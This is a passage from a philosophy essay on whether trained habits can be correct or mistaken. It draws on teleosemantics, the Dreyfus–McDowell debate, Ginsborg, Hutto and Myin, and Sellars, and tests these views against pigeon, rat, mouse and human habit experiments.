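Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics can't explain how anything first came to represent. She accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation. But selection also shaped hearts, which don't represent anything, so teleosemantics also requires that the rest of the system use a state in the right way to guide what it does. Wu thinks that a system organised like this is already using its states as representations. On her view, teleosemantics can explain how the system came to be organised this way only by appealing to an earlier system that already used its states as representations.

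She finds a similar gap in Dretske's account, which takes for granted a system in which C can acquire its job, and in Shea's requirement that a representation belong to a suitable architecture. Lynne Rudder Baker had already charged Dretske with circularity, a charge that Richardson (1996) discusses and rejects in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*.

Wu argues that it matters where an explanation stops, even if every explanation has to stop somewhere. Classical genetics could take genes for granted because it used them to explain inheritance and left their chemistry to others. But genetic replication can't explain how the first replicator appeared, and she thinks that teleosemantics makes the mistake of offering this sort of explanation.

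She invites counterexamples, and the urns look like one. Before the first round, the receiver "uses" the signals only in the sense that it draws from one urn after signal 1 and from another after signal 2. A vending machine that responds differently to different coins does the same. Neither signal means anything yet, and the rule for adding balls doesn't involve meaning. After thousands of rounds, the receiver responds to signal 1 as it does because the signal went with state A. The use came first, and it became representational through a process we can describe completely without assuming any representation.

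Wu could object that this describes only the physical basis and doesn't explain why the signals count as representations. But teleosemantics does explain this, since on that theory, to represent state A is to have the kind of history that signal 1 has. Someone may think the explanation is false, but it isn't circular.

She has a better reply. The states she wants to explain must stand for something, and the system must be sensitive to what they stand for. They must also be able to misrepresent in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an observer. The urns don't meet this last condition. The players add no ball after a failed round, whether the signal was false or the receiver mishandled a true one, so the model explains how a signal can be false but not how anything could treat it as false.

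Some naturalists would accept that division of labour. Chalmers, in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, thinks that teleological theories are promising for perception but "seem hopeless for complex concepts" such as democracy. He favours a two-tier theory, with one account for simple representations and another, based on inference, for the concepts people build on them. The force setting in a fielder's arm, if it represents anything, would belong to the lower tier, and the fielder's reasons for throwing to first base would belong to the upper.

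The urns start from nothing, but the fielder could already see the ball and intend to throw it before he began to practise. Wu distinguishes the question of how representation began from that of what determines the content of states in a system that already has some. The fielder's case raises only the second question. A normativist may suspect that the fielder's habits have content only because he has concepts. To defend that suspicion, she would have to explain why a signal in the urn game can be false when neither player has concepts.

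## Positions between the two: skill, a sense of fit, and directedness without content

The players in the urn game can't tell when a signal is false, but a fielder often knows he has thrown badly as the ball leaves his hand, before he sees where it goes and without being able to say what he did wrong. Teleosemantics doesn't need this feeling, because it derives content from history. Hubert Dreyfus and Hannah Ginsborg build on the feeling in different ways, and both think a trained response can be more than a mechanism even when no concept guides it. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, and Sellars long before them, set feelings aside and look for a relation between a response and the world that is weaker than a belief's.

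### Guidance by tension

Dreyfus took his account of skill from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he describes how an adult learns to drive. At first she follows rules, such as shifting into second gear at ten miles an hour. Later she goes by the sound of the engine. When she is competent but not yet expert, she may come off a motorway too fast and have to decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator, and she is shaken if the car skids. Such experiences strengthen the responses that work and weaken the others, until she no longer relies on the rules. As an expert, she slows down by the right amount without deciding anything. Chess grandmasters can play at five to ten seconds a move with little loss of quality, and Dreyfus infers that they hardly analyse at all.

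Dreyfus thinks a felt tension guides the expert when she follows no rule and has no picture of the result in mind. For example, a gallery visitor who feels too close to a painting or too far from it moves to relieve that feeling until she sees the painting well. She doesn't need to know what the right distance is. Likewise, a good tennis player senses whether his swing is getting closer to an optimum, although he couldn't describe the optimum.

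Dreyfus admits that this sounds like magic. It resembles the children's game where one player calls out "hot" or "cold" as another searches for an object, except that here nobody knows where the object is. He borrows an explanation from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied rabbits. On Freeman's theory, successes and failures shape the brain's possible states into something like a landscape of hills and valleys, and brain activity tends to run downhill. The slope at each point is enough to produce the next movement, so nothing has to represent the bottom of the valley.

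On this account, results correct a habit, and the habit has conditions under which it succeeds. Dreyfus accepts a minimal version of John Searle's view that every action has such conditions. He denies only that the person has to represent them. The expert doesn't have to give reasons for the details of what she does, because she has none. In a later paper, Dreyfus adds that she still takes responsibility for her skilled activity, since she could have stopped.

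His own comparisons leave no room for error. He likens the swing to a soap film, which local forces pull into a sphere, and the brain to a river flowing downhill. A bubble that bursts has made no error, and neither has a river that ends in a swamp. Presumably the felt tension makes the player different. But such feelings can mislead. After a winter of throwing heavy balls, the fielder may feel that his first throw of the spring is perfect until he sees it sail over the first baseman's head. So the standard can't simply be what feels right to him.

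Dreyfus could say that the standard is whatever brought satisfaction in the past, but that would put him closer to teleosemantics than he would like. He allows that Freeman's landscape is a representation in the "very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. Shea requires more than this of a representation, but not much more.

Dreyfus runs into the same problem when he discusses artificial neural networks, which he uses as a model of learning without stored memories. Suppose a network has learned to sort its training examples and then puts a new item in an unexpected class. We can say that it has failed to generalise, but Dreyfus points out that we can equally say it was sorting by a different similarity all along and the new item merely revealed this. Brandom calls this gerrymandering. Dreyfus answers that people generalise in roughly the same way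 because they have similar brains, their bodies lead them to meet things in a similar order, and similar outcomes satisfy them. That may well explain why people agree, but it doesn't explain why someone who generalises differently is wrong.

### Knoblauch and the concept of a thing to do

Dreyfus opened his dispute with McDowell in his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He objected that if concepts shape all of human perception, we can't share our basic perceptual skills with infants and animals. At first he took McDowell to mean that a skilled person applies general concepts from a detached point of view. McDowell replied that a concept can be as specific as the situation that calls for it, and that he had never thought of the mind as detached from bodily activity. Dreyfus conceded both points and looked for a case in which thinking and skill are separate.

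Dreyfus used the example of Knoblauch, who played second base for the New York Yankees. Debarry's dissertation on the debate begins with Dreyfus's version of the story. Knoblauch had been voted best infielder of the year, but then he began to throw wildly to first base, and one of his throws hit a spectator in the face. He could still make difficult plays that left him no time to think, but he went wrong on the easy ones. Dreyfus concluded that Knoblauch's throw had deteriorated because he had started to attend to its mechanics.

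Dreyfus builds an argument on this case in *The return of the myth of the mental*. Watching what we are doing is useful while we learn a skill or take advice from a coach, but he says that doing it during the performance reduces an expert to competence at best. He then argues that McDowell can't explain this decline. If the unreflective throw already involved concepts, reflection would only add more content of the same sort, and it is hard to see why that would do harm.

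McDowell answered with the example of a skilled woman catching a frisbee. She realises a concept of a thing to do, which might be *catching this*, without realising further concepts of how to move her wrist and fingers. A dog can make the same catch, but it has no concept of a thing to do. The woman's catch falls within the scope of her practical rationality, since she could have decided to let the frisbee go and she can say what she was doing. In the same way, Knoblauch's good throws realised the concept of throwing to first base. On this account, his concepts were still active when his trouble began, but he was wrongly treating parts of the throw, such as bringing his arm through correctly, as further things to do in their own right.

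Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, says he found this account of Knoblauch convincing. But he still worried that much milder self-monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, is enough to break an expert's flow.

By then McDowell and Dreyfus were arguing about whether a person who acts is always aware of herself as the one acting. McDowell holds that she is, even if she pays this "I do" no attention. Dreyfus quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's description of running for a streetcar, in which Sartre is aware of the streetcar and its pull on him but not of an "I". He also mentions a chess grandmaster who, when very short of time, sometimes sees his arm go out and make a move before he has taken in the position. Someone leaving a room, he adds, shapes her hand to the door handle without seeing it as a door handle. Dreyfus says such movements are not reflexes, since they respond to the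 situation and "can succeed or fail", but he finds no "I" in the experience who performs them.

Dreyfus also thinks McDowell makes a plain mistake about capacities. People exercise a capacity on particular occasions, so having one doesn't mean it is always operating. A woman who speaks French isn't speaking it in her sleep. McDowell could reply that some capacities change what a person does even when she isn't deliberately using them. Once the woman knows French, she can't hear a French conversation as mere noise. This is a fair point about listening, but it is much less clear that having the concept of a throw affects the angle of a thrower's elbow in a similar way.

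Dreyfus's evidence from experience is also open to dispute. In *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority*, Zahavi challenges Dreyfus's claim to be following the phenomenological tradition of Merleau-Ponty, Sartre and Heidegger, which studies experience as people live it. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a 2013 collection on the debate, Zahavi finds in both Sartre and Heidegger the view that unreflective experience already includes implicit self-awareness.

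In the same collection, McDowell says that Knoblauch, in his good years, was well aware that each throw was meant to put the runner out at first. The reviewer thinks this is true but banal, because it doesn't explain why Knoblauch released the ball exactly when he did. Experts can also be wrong about such details. Many cricket batsmen were convinced they kept their eye on the ball all the way to the bat, but experiments showed that they didn't. So if reasons guide the fine detail of a stroke, they are not the reasons the batsman would give.

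Barbara Montero questions the assumption, shared by Dreyfus and McDowell, that Knoblauch's throw was spoiled by his thinking about it. She points out that Knoblauch never said so. As a ballet dancer, she describes deliberating about how to respond to the music and whispering instructions such as "stretch-lift-whoosh" while dancing. The reviewer adds that very experienced pilots seem to analyse more than less experienced ones. If Montero is right, Dreyfus can no longer argue from the harm that thinking does. But that wouldn't show that McDowell is right, because a dancer's thoughts may help her performance while her ankles do much that she has no thoughts about.

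Joseph Rouse suggests that McDowell and Dreyfus are answering different questions. He reads McDowell as asking whether we can properly assess a performance by rational standards, and Dreyfus as asking whether the performer is actually using concepts. Both could then be right about the chess master, who is accountable to the rules and aims of chess but may be unable to describe any further the patterns he responds to. The reviewer thinks that this underestimates Dreyfus, who says that reasons capture only the coarse features of expert play. A manager can criticise a fielder for throwing to the wrong base, but not for the many small adjustments that made the throw a good one. McDowell says that rationality permeates all of expert play, including those adjustments.

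### How far apart to stand

Another of Dreyfus's examples does not involve expertise. People pick up from their culture a sense of how far to stand from someone they are talking to, though nobody teaches them a rule for it and most people couldn't state the distance. McDowell replied that habits of this sort fall entirely outside his thesis that rational mindedness pervades our lives, so they are not counterexamples to it.

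Levine, in *McDowell, Hegel, and Habits* (2015), argues that McDowell was wrong to exempt this habit and should have placed it within the scope of reason. One good reason to agree is that once McDowell has exempted one habit that people acquire without noticing and can't describe, Dreyfus can ask why the height of a fielder's elbow isn't exempt too. The exemption also looks wrong in itself, because people can reason about such a habit in fairly ordinary ways. A visitor who stands too close may learn from a friend that she has been making her hosts uncomfortable. She can be embarrassed about it, think the local custom silly, and decide to follow it anyway.

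If McDowell takes this advice, however, his thesis becomes weaker. The visitor had no concept of the right distance when she was standing too close. Her habit was open to reason only in the sense that she could later think about it and change it. Calling a habit conceptual would then describe what else its owner can do, and a naturalist like Turner could accept that without supposing that anything permeates the habit itself.

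### Why 42 comes next

A child who can recite the numbers learns to count by twos only by listening to others and copying them. One day she gets to 40 and says "42", though she doesn't remember hearing what comes after 40. An adult asks whether she should have said 43. The child is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next, but she may be unable to say why. She may not know what 40 plus 2 is, or have noticed that each number is two more than the last.

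Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, thinks this child already has a normative attitude to her answer. The child takes it to be what she ought to say, given what she has said so far, without deriving this from a rule. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity. In her other example, a child who doesn't yet have the concept *green* puts green toys in a box and feels that the green spoon belongs there and the blue one doesn't.

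A parrot could learn to sort the same toys. Ginsborg thinks the parrot's behavior and the child's have the same kind of explanation. Training explains why a parrot says "green" and not "grün". But if everything in its training was opaque and inedible as well as green, training alone doesn't explain why it says "green" in front of a green apple. The parrot must have an innate tendency to extend its training in that direction, and so must the child. Ginsborg says the child's sense that the spoon belongs in the box distinguishes her from the parrot, which responds blindly, but that sense isn't what makes her put the spoon there.

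She uses this to answer Kripke, who assumed that a woman can claim she ought to say 125 only if she can first establish that she has always meant plus. Ginsborg instead starts from the claim that 125 is the fitting answer given the woman's past answers, whatever she meant by them, and then explains meaning in terms of fit. On her account, to mean addition is to be disposed to give sums and, in giving each one, to take it to be fitting. This also leaves room for mistakes. If the woman forgets to carry and says 115, she has failed to give the answer she is disposed to regard as fitting.

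Johnson, the adult who never outgrew his tendency to forget to carry, is a harder case. When he says 115, that answer presumably seems fitting to him. Ginsborg has to say that he would find 125 fitting under better conditions, and to support this she relies on existing replies to Kripke about mistakes and finite dispositions. Miller argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) that her reply on finitude is inadequate. He also thinks she is wrong to give up the idea that speakers' understanding of a word guides their use of it.

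Another child might say "43" after "40" just as confidently as the first says "42". Ginsborg denies that the two are on a par. It is simply clear to us that 42 fits and 43 doesn't, and she thinks this intuition needs no rule behind it. She imagines a third child who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128. The numbers in this series are the neighbours of the Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of two). That child may be a genius, but she owes us an explanation, whereas a child who says "10" doesn't. Most people will agree with Ginsborg about these examples, but Kripke's sceptic will reply that he was asking what entitles us to agree.

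Thornton (2021), whose own theory requires tacit knowledge to have a conceptual structure, asks in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* whether the counting child has any conception of what she is doing. If she has none, there is nothing she is trying to do and could fail to do, and he can't see how she differs from the parrot. If she has one, even one that she can express only by pointing and giving examples, she is already in the space of reasons. Kripke's sceptic can then ask which conception she had, so the child's sense of fit no longer gives Ginsborg a new answer to him. Thornton prefers to say that the child has a conception of this local kind. A child's conception of green, for example, might cover bright green toys but leave her unsure about dark green glass. Thornton admits that this doesn't explain how anyone first enters the space of reasons.

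The first half of the dilemma needs more argument. A child who says "43", stops, and says "no, 42" has treated her own answer as a failure, and she doesn't seem to need a conception of the series to do it. A parrot might also change its response after a slip, but unlike Ginsborg's child, it wouldn't be taking its first answer back. Even so, Ginsborg doesn't give the naturalist what he wants. She says that her account is only partly reductive, because it takes for granted the attitude of finding a response appropriate and doesn't explain it in other terms.

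For Ginsborg, a trained habit can have something like correctness conditions before its owner can give reasons, provided that she has this attitude to what she does. The idea works better for counting than for throwing, because 42 only has to fit the numbers before it, while a throw also has to reach its target. After a winter of throwing heavy balls, a player's first throw of spring may feel exactly right because it fits her earlier throws, even though it goes over the first baseman's head.

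### Having a target without saying anything about it

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin accept much of the history that teleosemantics relies on but reject its conclusion. They agree that a correlation, such as the one between a tree's rings and its age, isn't enough for content. They call explaining where content comes from the "hard problem of content", and they think naturalists who speak of information in the brain usually pass over it.

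Teleosemantics adds natural selection and learning, and Hutto and Myin agree that these make a difference. A frog's snapping is directed at flies, and not just set off by them, because snapping at flies fed the frog's ancestors. But they think selection gives the response only a target, whereas a belief has its target under some description. Someone can believe that there is a fly on the leaf without believing that there is frog food there, even if flies and frog food are the same things. Selection doesn't settle which description applies, since a frog that eats the one eats the other. Hutto and Myin conclude that the frog's response is directed but has no content, which they think arrives only with the social practices in which people use public symbols.

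On this view, a trained habit can be corrected and is directed at something, but it has no truth conditions and is not accountable to the world. This will appeal to anyone who finds it odd to describe a throw as true or false. But a response can miss its target, and missing it may already be a way of being wrong.

Hutto and Myin can say that a frog snapping at a pellet has misfired, because its response has not done what such responses were selected to do. This failure need not involve falsehood, so their position holds up so far. A leaking heart also fails to do what hearts were selected to do, but it isn't mistaken about anything.

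The urn game is a better test because the players can earn their reward by luck even after the sender has sent the signal for state A in state B. Hutto and Myin would have to say that the sender's response was directed at state A and that state A was absent. This describes an error about which state the world was in, though they don't call it one. The sender was wrong, rather than unsuccessful, because the mistake depends on how the world was and not on how things turned out.

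There still seems to be no fact about how the signal described state A, as they could insist, but this doesn't help them much. A standard can be vague about some cases and plainly rule out others, as Shea's "flyish" rules out pellets. So if a response can occur when its target is absent, it seems to have a rough correctness condition, even if it has nothing as definite as the content of a sentence.

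Hutto and Myin have a better argument when they ask what the word "content" adds. We can say that months of practice with heavy balls had set the fielder's arm for a heavier ball than the one he threw, or that his arm represented the ball as heavier than it was. Hutto and Myin would drop the second description if it explains nothing that the first leaves out. A defender of Shea has to reply that the second description brings the throw under a general pattern, in which accurate states explain success and inaccurate ones explain failure. This adds little when the state is a single setting in one man's arm. It would add more if he also used that setting to catch the ball, because one inaccuracy would then explain two kinds of failure.

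### Sellars's recording robot

Sellars gave normativists the space of reasons, but he thought a mind could also fit the world in ways that fall outside it. In *Being and Being Known* (1960) he imagined a robot that moves about, sends out radiation and registers what comes back. When it meets a triangular object, it prints the shape, place and time on a tape. It can also scan its tape and add to it. After enough entries in which thunder follows lightning, it prints a general entry to that effect, and from then on an entry for lightning leads it to print one for thunder. As the robot travels, the picture of its surroundings on the tape becomes more detailed.

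Sellars meant "picture" literally, though the tape looks nothing like a landscape. Picturing is a relation between two sets of things in the natural world, the marks on the tape and the objects around the robot. The pattern of the marks corresponds to the pattern of the objects because of how the robot works. If we removed the tape from the robot, the marks wouldn't picture anything, since picturing depends on how the robot produces the marks and acts on them. An engineer could describe all this without saying how anything ought to be.

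In Sellars's view, meaning is different. When we say that the German word "rot" means red, we are classifying the word by its role in German, which is the role "red" has in English, rather than reporting a natural relation between a noise and a colour. These roles consist of norms about what speakers should say and infer.

In *Mental Events* (1981), Sellars argued that a rat or a bee has inner states that work as a map of its surroundings and its own position in them. Roughly, one of these states represents a place if it is central to the animal's strategy for getting there. Natural selection can produce such systems, and learning can fill in the details. An animal may also pass from a state that represents lightning to one that represents thunder. Sellars was willing to call this a kind of inference, although the animal has no word for "if" and can't ask whether the step was a good one.

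So Sellars, unlike most of those who adopted his idea of the space of reasons, holds that a trained creature's states can be accurate or inaccurate as a matter of fact. He thinks only creatures with a language can answer for reasons. The fielder's arm is a doubtful case for him, because a map needs many elements that vary together, and a single setting for the force of a throw is hardly that. The case would be stronger if the setting were part of a larger system that also tracked the runner and the bag.

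Sellars's followers disagree about whether he was entitled to both halves of his view. Jim O'Shea explains why in a paper in the *Proceedings of the Graduate Philosophy Conference on Normativity*, edited by Achourioti, Andrade and Staudacher (2009). Sellars held that to call a state knowledge is not to describe it empirically. He also held that in describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things". But people's thinking is part of the world, and if thinking is essentially normative, science seems unable to describe all of it. Brandom, McDowell and Richard Rorty, known as left-wing Sellarsians, keep the space of reasons and treat Sellars's faith in science as outdated. Right-wing Sellarsians, including Millikan and Paul Churchland, keep picturing and look to biology or neuroscience to explain it.

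O'Shea thinks Sellars found a way to keep both. Adults believe that a child ought to say "green" in front of green things and not in front of red ones, and they train her until she does. A scientist could describe the resulting reliable causal link between green things and her remarks without using the word "ought", but the link exists because the adults accepted a norm. In O'Shea's phrase, our pictures of the world are "the causal shadows of norms". In an early paper, Sellars wrote that rules ultimately affect behaviour through the Law of Effect, the psychologists' principle that reward and punishment shape what creatures do. A coach who praises good throws passes on a standard in this way. A fielder's habit also changes when his throw sails into the stands, but in that case nobody is passing on a standard to him.

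This reconciliation fits the robot and the bee less well. No community of bees holds that a bee ought to have an accurate map. If picturing requires norms, bees don't literally picture their surroundings. If it doesn't, a state outside the space of reasons can fit the world or fail to fit it, and a normativist can no longer argue that a habit lacks correctness conditions just because it is outside that space. O'Shea's reading is persuasive about people, but he says little about cases like the robot and the bee, which would decide the question.

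Picturing has its own difficulty, which gives the left wing its best argument. Suppose a fault makes the robot print "triangular" for every square and "square" for every triangle. We would say its tape is full of errors, but the marks still correspond perfectly to the objects if we read "triangular" as standing for squares. Correspondence alone can't determine which reading is right, and neither can the robot's wiring, since the fault is now part of it. A left-wing Sellarsian will say that only a norm can. For the robot, that norm would be its builder's intention, and for us, the standards of our language.

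Millikan, who studied with Sellars, instead uses history to determine what the entries mean. On her account, the right reading is the one on which the accuracy of past entries explains why the robot, or the bee, still makes entries in that way. This assumes that the way of making entries persisted because it produced accurate ones. If the robot's builder had kept whichever model filled its tape fastest, there would be no reason to expect the entries to be about triangles.

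## Whether trained habits track the world or only past rewards: experiments with animals and people

An experimenter who trains a pigeon decides which responses to reward with food, so she can make what is rewarded differ from what is true and see which one the bird's habit follows. Turner's claim about the fielder assumes that reward and truth go together. Success strengthens the throws that reach first base, so practice fits his arm to the ball and the distance. This assumption is mostly right on a baseball field but sometimes fails in the laboratory, and a habit can look well fitted to the world until somebody changes one thing about the situation.

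### Pigeons that sorted cancer slides

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues taught pigeons to tell malignant breast tissue from benign. Each bird pecked at a slide on a touchscreen and then chose between a blue button and a yellow one. One button brought food if the tissue was malignant, and the other if it was benign. After a wrong choice, the bird got no food and saw the same slide again until it chose correctly.

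Four pigeons were trained on 24 slides, half of which showed malignant tissue. In fifteen days their accuracy rose from 50 per cent, or chance, to 85 per cent. The experimenters then mixed in 24 new slides. They gave food for either choice on these slides, so that the birds couldn't learn the answers from the test. On the first day, the birds classified 87 per cent of the familiar slides and 85 per cent of the new ones correctly.

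Four other pigeons trained for eighty days to classify masses on 20 mammograms (breast X-rays). The task is hard even for radiologists, who scored about 80 per cent on the same set of masses. Two of the birds reached about 80 per cent, and the other two stayed at about 60 per cent. On the first day of testing with new pictures, the four birds averaged 71 per cent on the familiar pictures and 50 per cent on the new ones. Over the next four days they averaged 74 and 44 per cent. Even the two best birds did no better than chance on the new pictures, and Levenson and colleagues concluded that the birds had memorised the old ones.

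During training, the best mammogram birds did nearly as well as the tissue birds. The same kind of feedback had corrected both groups, and an observer couldn't have told from their training scores that one habit would carry over to new cases and the other wouldn't. Turner is right that feedback fits a habit to the world, but the twenty training pictures are also part of the world, and a habit can fit them without carrying over to new ones.

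Even the pigeons trained on tissue slides seem to have learned to respond to dark, crowded tissue, a good but imperfect sign of cancer, rather than to cancer itself. The malignant slides tended to be darker and to have more contrast. When four more pigeons trained on slides in a single shade of purple, with the brightness evened out, they reached 85 per cent in training but only about 70 per cent on new slides. The benign slide the birds found hardest was densely packed with cells, as cancers often are, and one of the difficult malignant slides had unusually few.

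On Shea's theory, a state is about whatever most directly explains its past success. The birds succeeded because a certain button brought food when a certain kind of slide was showing. Cancer mattered to that success only because the experimenters used it to decide which pecks to reward. On the test trials both buttons brought food, so a bird that pecked "malignant" at a crowded but harmless new slide was right that the button would bring food, even though a pathologist would say it had misclassified the tissue. Levenson and colleagues scored those choices as correct or incorrect only for their own purposes. A naturalist who accepts Shea's theory should probably also accept that the pecks were never about cancer.

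Brandom could treat the tissue birds as parrots that discriminate unusually well, since they don't connect "malignant" with anything else, such as surgery. The failure with mammograms doesn't help his case, because a medical student who had crammed twenty pictures would fail on new ones in the same way, and her wrong answers would still be judgments. So on his view, the ability to generalise doesn't separate a judgment from a mere response. He would have more to explain if a pigeon that had learned to sort slides began to use its verdicts for some new purpose without further training. A naturalist would have had a problem if the tissue birds had also dropped to 50 per cent and experiments of this sort always came out that way, because feedback would then fit habits only to the occasions of training.

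### Food that comes anyway

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner removed the connection between response and reward. In an experiment described in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), a clock-controlled feeder gave hungry pigeons food every fifteen seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree exactly on how often each occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

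Skinner thought the explanation was obvious. Whatever a bird happened to be doing when food arrived became slightly more likely, so the bird was more likely to be doing it when food next arrived, which strengthened the habit further. One bird learned to hop from side to side while food came once a minute. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before nearly stopping. He wrote that such a bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its movements and the food.

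Theories that derive content from history make it hard to say that the pigeon was mistaken about what brought the food. Its hop never produced anything, and nothing the hop corresponded to explains why food arrived, so on those theories the hop has no content and can't be false. Human superstitions are different. A pitcher who refuses to step on the foul line may believe that stepping on it loses games. This belief is false, and it can get its content from his many other thoughts about lines and games. The pigeon had no other thoughts that could give its hop content in this way.

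Turner could correctly object that there was no feedback here, since the food was an effect of the clock and not of the hop. But a second pigeon might hop in the same way because hopping does open its food hopper. Only the second pigeon's habit would be accountable to the world in Turner's factual sense, even though whatever strengthens habits in a pigeon's brain would have worked the same way in both birds. Millikan would readily accept this, but it is harder to accept for someone who wants accountability to follow from the psychology of habituation alone.

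A normativist can cite the pigeon's hop as a case where reward built a habit without supplying any standard for it. She would have to reconsider if a pigeon stood still for one interval, ate anyway, and gave up hopping, because it would seem to have found out that the food didn't depend on hopping. Skinner's birds had roughly this opportunity, since he mentions that food sometimes arrived when a bird had not just made its response, but their habits survived.

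Skinner's explanation may be wrong, however. As Steele (2019) explains, it predicts that whatever a bird was doing when the first few deliveries came should become more frequent as the next feeding approaches, and that this behavior should vary from bird to bird. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Simmelhag watched them for dozens of sessions and recorded their behavior in each second after feeding, using sixteen categories.

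In the last part of the interval, almost every bird came to peck at the wall that held the food hopper. The turning and wing-flapping varied between birds, but they came soon after a meal and food rarely followed them directly, so accidental reward can't easily explain them. The pattern changed little when Staddon and Simmelhag required a peck at a lighted key before food would come.

Pigeons peck at grain, so pecking when food is due may be part of how a pigeon reacts to food. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) point out that Staddon and Simmelhag favoured this explanation for most of their data, but not all. In a related 1969 experiment that Staddon and Simmelhag cite, pigeons kept pecking a lighted key even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food that would have followed, so the habit persisted despite real feedback against it.

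In *Upon Further Reflection*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner says he is still "quite sure" of his original observation and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. The review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* examines both sides critically. It faults some later experimenters for recording too few kinds of movement to test Skinner's claim that each bird develops its own movement.

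If Staddon and Simmelhag are right, the pigeons are a poor example of a habit that isn't accountable to the world. A peck that begins when food is due and continues until it comes is well timed, and a naturalist could take it as an accurate sign that food is near, though it does nothing to bring the food. Even Skinner's hopping bird usually waited ten to twenty seconds after eating before it started again, so its timing fitted the world, whether or not the hop did. But then results didn't shape the peck in the way Turner's fielder shapes his throw, and much of the fit would have come from the evolution of pigeons.

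### Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food or merely because the lever is there. The rat first learns to press the lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, or with the lever disabled, it then eats the same pellets and an injection of lithium chloride makes it sick. Afterwards it won't eat them. The test is whether it still presses the lever when pressing produces nothing, so that it can't learn by pressing that it no longer likes the pellets. To stop pressing because of the sickness, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

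*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food pellets. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson reported that rats which had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they had an aversion to them. Adams (1982) compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. After acquiring the aversion, the 100-pellet rats again pressed less than controls without it, but the 500-pellet rats pressed just as much as their controls. When the lever began to deliver pellets again, every group with the aversion pressed less than the controls. So the heavily trained rats did dislike the food, but the dislike did not affect their pressing until the food reappeared.

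Repetition can't fully explain this insensitivity. In another of Adams's experiments, some rats received most of their pellets free, with the levers withdrawn, and their pressing became just as insensitive. Dickinson later suggested that insensitivity depends on whether the animal still experiences a connection between its behaviour and its rewards. A rat that presses at a steady high rate never finds out what happens when it doesn't press. *Keyboard Shortcuts?*, a set of lecture slides, describes a 2011 experiment in which people trained on a single action kept performing it for a film clip they had tired of, while people who had practised choosing between two actions switched to the other action.

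Long training doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. Nelson reports that Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats to make several responses for different rewards, and the most practised response still depended on whether the rats wanted the reward. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that after at least 100 sessions of working for alcohol, rats still pressed the lever less if they were given free alcohol beforehand. Even when devaluation reduces pressing, rats don't stop altogether, according to the lecture notes *minor action puzzle*, which conclude that habit and goal-directed control are two processes that can both contribute to the same action.

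A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants needn't be wrong about the lever. The rat's taste has changed, but the lever would still have produced pellets if the experimenter had allowed it. To find out whether a habit answers to the facts, an experimenter has to change a fact, such as what pressing the lever does. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, changed both the animals' desire for the reward and the effect of pressing. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, some for two days on the final schedule and some for seven. After drinking their fill of the flavour they had been working for, the briefly trained mice pressed less and the others didn't. The experimenters then reversed the rule, so that the drink came by itself every 20 seconds but each press restarted the wait. The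 mice with more training pressed more than the others in this test, and so they got fewer drinks.

This is awkward for Turner, because in these mice more practice made the habit less responsive to feedback when the world changed. He could fairly reply that a fielder's practice varies much more than a mouse's, and that the mice's habit fitted the rule in force when it formed. He could also point to Adams's heavily trained rats, which pressed less once pressing produced the unpleasant pellets again. Their habit could still be corrected, but only by the results of pressing, not by what they had learned elsewhere.

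The briefly trained rats are a problem for normativists instead. Pressing the lever had never brought them a disgusting pellet, yet they pressed less, apparently because they had connected two facts, that pressing produced pellets and that the pellets were now disgusting. Dickinson said that "knowledge about the relation between the action and the goal" controlled their pressing. This seems to fall between mere conditioning and giving up a commitment in Brandom's sense. Brandom can deny that the rats were reasoning, since nobody could ask them for their reasons. But he then has to say what they lacked apart from the ability to answer, and he can no longer use the parrot as his example of an animal without language, because it connected its squawk with nothing.

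### Why it is hard to give a student a habit

The same method has mostly failed to produce habits in people. It succeeded in a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, who trained 31 people to press keys for snacks and then had them eat their fill of one snack. Those who had practised for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had practised for one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failures to get such an effect from longer training, two of them with Tricomi's task.

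In another of their experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock equipment. More practice didn't make the students more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist.

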